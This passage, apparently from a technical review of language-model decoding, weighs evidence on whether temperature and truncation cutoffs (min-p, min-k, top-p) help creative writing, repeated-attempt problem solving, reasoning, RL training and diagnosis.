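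Only one score, the 7.80 for diversity, suggests a large gain from high temperature. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the underlying data give 5.80, which is lower than every diversity score at temperature 1. With that correction, the highest diversity score for min-p is 7.10 at temperature 2 and 6.97 at temperature 1. The standard errors are about 0.35, so the difference is too small to be meaningful.

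In the second study, people read only one story per setting, so their diversity scores can't measure how much stories differ from one another. Plain sampling at temperature 2 scored about 1, down from nearly 8 in the first study. The new order of temperature and cutoff can't explain this drop, because plain sampling has no cutoff. The first study's software may have applied a default cutoff, or the second study's stricter instructions may have changed how people scored.

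A smaller automated test by Nguyen and colleagues addresses more directly whether admitting improbable tokens makes writing more creative. A GPT-4 model rated stories by Mistral-7B on a ten-point scale. With min-p, the average creativity score fell from 5.56 at temperature 0.5 to 3.44 at 2 and 1.78 at 3. Originality fell similarly, from 5.07 to 3.04 and then 1.81. The stories had to follow a fixed data format, which may have made high temperatures more harmful, but the judge did not rate stranger text as more original.

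### Min-k sampling

Rules that keep the same tokens at every temperature should avoid some of this damage. *Min-k Sampling* proposes one such rule, which cuts the ranked list of tokens at its steepest relative drop, and reports both automated and human ratings. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp compared responses to 500 creative-writing prompts with greedy output. Four native English speakers judged 200 pairs of continuations in random order, choosing one or declaring a tie.

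The researchers report that min-k consistently improved text quality, even at extreme temperatures. With 200 pairs and no ties, one method would have to win at least 115 for the result to be significant, so the sample can detect only fairly large preferences. The raters also chose the text they preferred, and a text can win by being coherent without being creative. As with min-p, the result is stronger evidence for using a better cutoff at high temperatures than for using high temperatures.

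### Word lists and random nouns

Stories are hard to score, so some researchers use tests from psychology. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program turns the words into embeddings and averages the distance between every pair,

$$100\,\big(1-\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\big),$$

using the first seven valid words. Among people, higher scores go with better results on other creativity tests.

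Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, gave the test to commercial and open models, with 500 responses each at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and, where possible, 1.5. Higher temperatures raised the scores of some model families and lowered those of others. No family, at any temperature, scored higher than a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary.

The random program wins because the test measures only how different the words are, not how apt. A decoder that allows more improbable words could raise its score in the same way. Nakajima and colleagues therefore propose a version in which every noun must also relate to a cue. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash offered words such as "harmony", "coalition" and "fragmentation". On this version, smaller models often scored best, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and produced less varied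 lists. The researchers suspect that training and alignment cause the shift, which would fit the loss of diversity after post-training.

The original test can still help compare models that answer it as intended, even though random nouns score higher. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 55 models with their results on other benchmarks. Models that did better on the word test also tended to do better on three creative-writing benchmarks, with correlations of 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61. The link remained after the researchers controlled for general ability.

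Scores on the word test did not predict how much a model's responses varied when it answered the same request repeatedly. Their correlations with the two benchmarks of output diversity were 0.30 and 0.06, neither significant. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the word test but used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40, even at a requested temperature of 2. Schapiro and colleagues sampled without a cutoff, so a cutoff can't have caused this repetition, although some commercial services may not apply such a high temperature.

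In a comparison of five base models with their instruction-following versions, instruction training raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words across 40 lists from 296 to 97. The instruction-trained models are therefore better for someone who wants one good list, but someone collecting many ideas would get more from the base models.

### Ranking three temperatures

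*Before and After Temperature* (Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that randomness has a strong and predictable effect on creativity. In the study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the three responses to each prompt by creativity. Three of the paper's authors did the same for 150 prompts, without knowing each response's temperature.

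The researchers then looked for a property of the token probabilities that would predict the rankings. The best predictor was based on the number of top-ranked tokens needed to reach 90% of the probability at each step. The 10th percentile of this number across a response had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the automated judges and 0.87 with the human majority. Perplexity and three other standard measures reached at most about 0.76.

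The high correlations come almost entirely from one temperature, 1.5. GPT-4o ranked the response generated at that temperature last on 499 of the 500 prompts, Gemini on all 500, and the human raters on practically every one. At 1.5, 88% of the tokens drawn were outside the model's top 200, so the text can hardly have made sense. The instructions also told every judge to penalise incoherence.

With only three items to rank, a measure needs only to identify the broken one to get a high correlation. The table shows how two simple measures would score, one that only detects temperature 1.5 and one that rises steadily with temperature.

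| Judges' ranking, best first | Detects 1.5 only | Rises with temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0.8, then 0.3, then 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 tied, then 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

If judges divide evenly between the first two rankings, the count's correlation with their rankings averages 0.87 and perplexity's averages 0.75. These are close to the published figures, and ties can account for the difference between 0.87 and the published 0.92. The count scored higher than perplexity, but it averaged exactly 1 at temperatures of both 0.3 and 0.8. It therefore did not separate the two temperatures that produced coherent text, and is best described as a detector of gibberish. Perplexity does change between those temperatures, and scored worse for that reason. The count uses the probabilities before temperature is applied, so temperature can affect it only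 through the text already generated.

The findings of Parupudi and colleagues are compatible with the mixed results of Nakajima and colleagues. Parupudi and colleagues compared two coherent temperatures with an incoherent one, and the large difference in coherence largely determined the ranking. The word test requires only a list of valid nouns, ignores whether they suit any purpose, and mostly compares settings at which models still work. Scores can therefore fall steeply above some temperature without showing a consistent trend below it.

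The comparison between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.8 is more relevant to ordinary use. Excluding ties, each automated judge preferred the response at 0.8 on about 58% of prompts, so moderate randomness may slightly improve how automated judges rate a single response. The human raters' average ranks for the two temperatures were almost identical.

### Asking for several answers at once

A prompt can also produce variety without a higher temperature or a looser cutoff. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed one such method, verbalized sampling, in 2025. For example, a user asks the model for five metaphors for time instead of one, with a probability for each, and then draws one from the list. In creative writing, the researchers found that this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompts.

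The sameness of ordinary answers has been attributed partly to the people whose preferences guide post-training, who tend to favour familiar text. A model asked for one metaphor for time usually answers "river". In a list, "river" comes first and repeating it would be odd, so "thief" or "weaver" can become a probable next word, which even a strict cutoff may keep. If the model also states a probability for each answer, it writes those figures as text, and they need not match the probabilities it gives its tokens.

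Zhang and colleagues report that the method did not reduce factual accuracy, but this probably depends on what the user does with the list of answers. If a model lists Canberra at 90% and Sydney at 5% for Australia's capital, choosing the most probable entry gives the right answer, while drawing at random sometimes gives a wrong one. When the model does not know a person's birthday, a list of five different dates contains at least four false ones. For a story or a metaphor, all five entries can be good, and the user gets a choice that a single answer would not offer.

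## Search and problem solving that depend on improbable steps

Computer programs, unlike stories, can be checked with tests, so a user can ask a model for many programs and keep one that passes. An improbable token may then be worth sampling even if it usually leads to a program that fails, and a cutoff could remove a token that every working solution needs.

### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers call this approach repeated sampling and score it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $q$, then

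$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k.$$

Suppose the only solution to a problem needs a token with probability 0.02, after which the model always succeeds. The chance of finding the solution in 100 attempts is 87%. If the top token at that step has probability 0.6, min-p at 0.1 removes every token below 0.06, including the one needed, and the success rate is zero however many attempts the user makes. A looser cutoff might keep the token and remove others that together hold a fifth of the probability. Rescaling would then raise the token's probability to 0.025 and the chance of success in 100 attempts to 92%.

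An improbable solution doesn't always contain an improbable step. A path of three tokens, each with probability 0.27, has a probability of about 0.02, but top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 always keep a token with probability 0.27. These cutoffs block a solution only if at least one of its tokens is improbable enough for them to remove.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. They wrote 164 problems with automatic tests, a set called HumanEval, and generated $n=200$ programs for each. If $c$ of the programs are correct, the estimate for one problem is

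$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ programs that contain a correct one. Putting $c/n$ into the simpler formula gives a result that is too low on average.

Codex solved 28.8% of the programming problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. A smaller version did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100. However, Chen and colleagues used a top-p cutoff of 0.95 throughout, so all of this improvement came from programs that the cutoff allowed.

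Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, point out that unlimited attempts would solve every problem if the model gave every possible text a probability above zero. A cutoff that removes improbable words breaks that condition, but in practice the number of attempts is limited anyway. In their experiments, allowing 250 attempts instead of one raised the share of real software issues that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct could fix from 15.9% to 56%.

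Making more attempts at a single temperature eventually stops helping. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 13,312 attempts at each of 30 competition problems at one temperature. It solved no more problems than it had with 1,024 attempts, after GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning so that lucky guesses could be excluded. The model solved two more problems when the attempts were spread over many temperatures.

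Wu and colleagues also tested four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, making 1,024 attempts at each of 12 temperatures. This solved 7.3 percentage points more problems on average than 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.6 alone, but used about 12 times as many attempts. They conclude that some hard problems are solvable only at certain temperatures. In their example, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. This is weak evidence, because if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, the model would still fail every attempt at 0.9 about 13% of the time. The example also doesn't favour more randomness, since the model succeeded at the lower temperature.

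### Reasoning that starts with a less probable word

Greedy decoding can hide an ability the model has. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave base models questions without asking for reasoning. They took the ten most probable first tokens for each answer and continued greedily from each one.

One problem was to find the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs only 60% of that. Greedy decoding gave $60. Starting with "We", the tenth-ranked first token, led to a worked calculation and the right answer, $64. Top-k would have kept that token with k set to 10 but removed it with k set to 5.

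Wang and Zhou chose among the ten answers by averaging the gap in probability between the top two candidates for each token of the final answer. The average gap was 0.994 for $64 and 0.029 for $60, the answer from greedy decoding. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote of ten sampled answers | 12.9% | 40.6% |
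| Ten first tokens, most confident final answer | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| One answer, with a prompt to reason step by step | 17.5% | 75.1% |

Ordinary sampling helped little because the models nearly always began with a direct answer. Confidence was useful for choosing between paths only when it was measured on the final answer. On the first 100 questions, choosing the path with the highest total probability gave PaLM-2 an accuracy of 37%, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 72% for choosing the path with the most confident final answer.

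A prompt can also make the better opening probable, and for PaLM-2 prompting worked better than branching. Post-training has a similar effect. The gain from branching on Mistral-7B fell from 15.2 points in the base model to 7.0 in the instruction-following version. Current reasoning models already begin by reasoning, so they need this rare step less.

### Protecting rare tokens during training

Rare tokens also matter when a model learns by trial and error. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each mathematics problem eight times and a program checks the answers. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in above-average attempts and lowers that of the tokens in below-average ones.

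Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" can open a new line of reasoning, but training suppresses them because they are much more common in unsuccessful attempts. The model's attempts become more alike, and its accuracy stops improving and can then collapse. Rewarding the model for higher entropy to counter this also encourages words that make no sense in a calculation, such as "cost" and "fine". This reward lowered the average score of Qwen3-14B on five mathematics benchmarks from 57.4% to 50.4%.

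Huang and colleagues therefore filter the noise before protecting anything. Their filter is a loose form of min-p that removes tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability and rescales the rest. The protection applies when the model has drawn one of the least probable tokens in the training batch (the lowest 1% for this model), the token passes the filter, and the attempt scored below average. Training then adds the penalty

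$$\sum_x p_f(x)\,\ln\frac{p_f(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ is the model's distribution and $p_f$ the filtered one. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of any surviving token approaches zero. Tokens that the filter removed have $p_f=0$ and add nothing.

Suppose the top token has probability 0.9, "wait" has 0.03 and "cost" has 0.001. The filter's threshold is 0.018, so it keeps "wait" and removes "cost". Min-p at 0.05, an ordinary setting for writing text, would have a threshold of 0.045 and remove both.

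The method needs both steps because filtering alone doesn't stop training from suppressing "wait", and protection alone would also preserve irrelevant words. When the researchers removed the filter, accuracy collapsed. A probability threshold works as a filter because the useful rare words were, on average, more probable than the irrelevant ones. The two groups still overlap, so the threshold removes some useful words and keeps some irrelevant ones.

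With both steps, Qwen3-14B scored 60.17%, compared with 57.51% for the best rival method. On the older Qwen2.5-32B, the lead was about one point. When training reused attempts from earlier versions of the model, the method did not beat its best rival on either model. These figures are each method's best score at any point in training, which probably makes every method look somewhat better than it is. The results support keeping rare tokens during training. They give little evidence about whether users should sample them afterwards, because the final tests used greedy decoding or a temperature of 0.6.

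### Evidence that improbable steps mostly cause errors

Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, argue that low confidence during a reasoning task usually means the model is about to make a mistake. They let small models sample only at steps where the top token's probability fell in a chosen range, used greedy decoding everywhere else, and took a majority vote. Sampling at the least confident steps did not measurably improve accuracy and produced few new answers. The largest gains came from sampling at steps where the top token had a probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

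They therefore propose switching to greedy decoding when the top token's probability is below 0.3, where min-p would admit more tokens. With 32 attempts per problem, this switch raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K from 38.6% to 40.6% but didn't help a 3-billion-parameter model. Removing every token with a probability below 0.05 worked better on the smaller model, which reached 46.7%.

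A majority vote ignores rare successes, so pass@k is a fairer test of whether a cutoff loses solutions. For the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the floor of 0.05 raised pass@32 from 92.2% to 95.6% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and lowered it from 93.3% to 92.6% on the 2024 edition. Each edition has 30 problems, so the larger change is about one problem. The floor would remove a "wait" whose probability is 0.03, but the model evidently had other ways to reach nearly all the same solutions.

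Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, looked for the exact positions where randomness causes errors. They define the sampling risk after a partial answer $x$ as

$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \sum_v p(v)\,R(x,v),$$

where $R$ is 1 if greedy decoding from that point reaches the right final answer and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is the next token. In one problem about sports equipment, Llama-3.1-8B had written "So the cleats cost". Continuing with 20 led to the right total of 115, and continuing with 30 led to 105. Many positions in a calculation are harmless, but a wrong number at one of these can ruin the answer.

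Their method, selective sampling, trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise risky positions. It decodes greedily at those positions and samples at a high temperature with min-p at 0.1 elsewhere. The researchers drew 25 answers per problem at a range of temperatures and plotted accuracy against variety of wording among the correct answers. The table gives the area under the resulting curve; higher is better.

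| Problems | Min-p alone | Selective sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GSM-Symbolic (GSM8K problems rebuilt from templates) | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Competition prealgebra | 0.25 | 0.30 |

At temperatures of 0.5 or less, the two methods performed similarly. At temperature 1, selective sampling decoded greedily at about 2% of positions on GSM8K, 10% on GSM-Symbolic and 37% on the prealgebra problems. (The paper labels the values 0.02, 0.10 and 0.37 as percentages, but they are almost certainly fractions.) The idea that a few critical positions cause the errors therefore fits the grade-school problems better than the harder ones.

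The classifier cannot learn where randomness would correct a wrong answer, because Troshin and colleagues trained it only on problems that greedy decoding had solved. On those problems $R(x)$ was always 1, so a different token could only do harm or make no difference. If greedy decoding fails and a token with probability 0.02 leads to the solution, the risk is $0-0.02$, a negative number, and the training data contained no such cases.

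### Searching inside the cutoff

Repeated sampling wastes computation because many attempts come out the same. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, a later paper by Li and colleagues, replaces random draws with a systematic search of the tokens a cutoff allows. The method first generates a greedy answer and records every position where the cutoff left more than one token. It then returns to the unexplored alternative whose path so far has the highest probability, completes that path greedily, and repeats.

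Suppose a cutoff leaves three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two random draws will often give the same answer, so on average they cover 73% of the probability. Listing the two most probable answers covers 90%.

The table shows the percentage of HumanEval programming problems solved with each approach, using a floor of 0.05 for both.

| Qwen2.5 model | Attempts | Random sampling | Enumeration |
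|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 2 | 32.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.5 billion | 8 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| 7 billion | 2 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
| 7 billion | 8 | 88.4 | 87.2 |
| 14 billion | 2 | 73.2 | 76.8 |
| 14 billion | 8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |

Enumeration helps most when there are few attempts. With eight attempts, the larger models gained or lost at most two problems out of 164.

For the smallest model, the floor itself did more good than harm. Plain sampling at temperature 1 solved 33.5% of the problems in eight attempts, compared with 47.6% with the floor. But lowering the temperature to 0.6 did just as well, at 48.2%. These results don't show what solutions the cutoff excludes, because enumeration can't reach any that need a removed token. Li and colleagues acknowledge that covering more of the probability may not help when correct answers are in low-probability regions.

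### Rare diagnoses

In medicine, an unusual diagnosis may be correct because the patient has a rare disease. In *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o four simulated emergency cases and asked for three possible diagnoses, the most likely first. They ran each case 250 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, both with and without physical examination findings, for a total of 10,000 responses.

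When the examination was included, the model put the right diagnosis first every time at temperature 0 and 89.4% of the time at temperature 1. The average number of different diagnoses per case rose from 4.5 to 26.25. Because the model already got all four cases right at temperature 0, more randomness could not have improved its accuracy.

The runs without the examination are a better test, because two of the diagnoses then never came first in the model's responses at temperature 0. These were myxedema coma, a life-threatening form of thyroid failure, and ascending cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts.

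| Temperature | Myxedema coma first | Myxedema coma in the list | Cholangitis in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 93.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 82.8% | 0% |

A higher temperature sometimes moved myxedema coma to first place, but more often dropped it from the list. A doctor who saw it listed second or third could order a thyroid test, so the response at temperature 0 was more useful. Without the examination findings of jaundice and signs of pain in the upper right abdomen, cholangitis never appeared in 1,250 responses across this temperature range.

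Jarrett and colleagues tested only four cases on one older model, and no reasoning models, so their results can't settle the question. They recommend widening exploration with better prompts or by combining several responses, rather than by raising the temperature. Asking for three diagnoses already provided much of this wider exploration, as asking for several metaphors at once does in creative writing.

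### When a cutoff costs discoveries

How much a cutoff on improbable words harms problem solving depends first on whether anyone can recognise a rare correct solution. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempt mathematics problems whose answers they knew. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. When a majority vote or a trained scoring model had to pick the answer, accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Without a reliable checker, a cutoff that removed those rare solutions would have barely lowered accuracy.

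Checkers are common in programming and formal mathematics, where testing an answer is much easier than finding it. With facts, testing an answer is often no easier than finding it, because someone who can check a guessed birthday against a register of births can look up the date there instead. Sampling many improbable answers therefore usually helps little in the tasks where people most fear fabrication.

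The number of attempts matters as much as the checker. If a cutoff removes a solution that the model would otherwise produce 2% of the time, a user who asks once loses a 2% chance of success. The loss is 18% with ten attempts and 87% with 100. *CarBoN* (2025), which learns a suitable temperature for each problem, found that the best temperature rose with both the problem's difficulty and the number of attempts. *DoubtLess* (2026) reports that Qwen3's developers recommend a temperature of 0.6, top-k of 20 and top-p of 0.95 for reasoning. Those settings are sensible for one answer, but someone planning thousands of attempts at a hard problem has reason to try looser ones.

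A rare step is also more likely to change the whole approach if it comes early, because it can affect everything after it. When Li and colleagues searched the earliest branches first, the smallest model solved 51.2% of the programming problems in eight attempts, compared with 31.7% when they searched the latest first. Code has places throughout where an early choice can matter in this way, since the difficult tokens tend to come at the start of a block. *Hot or Cold?* (2023) varied the temperature from token to token, which raised the share of HumanEval problems that the model CodeGeeX solved in 15 attempts from 36.0% to 40.9%.

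A rule that loosens the cutoff only at the start would still miss some solutions. The problem that Wu and colleagues saw solved twice in 1,024 attempts is to count the values of $x$ between 0 and $2\pi$ for which $\sin(7\pi\sin(5x))$ equals zero. Essentially the only way to solve it is to rewrite the condition as $\sin(5x)=k/7$ for whole numbers $k$ from −7 to 7 and count the solutions. In the failed attempts they describe at the higher temperature, the model estimated where the curve crosses zero and never rewrote the condition this way.
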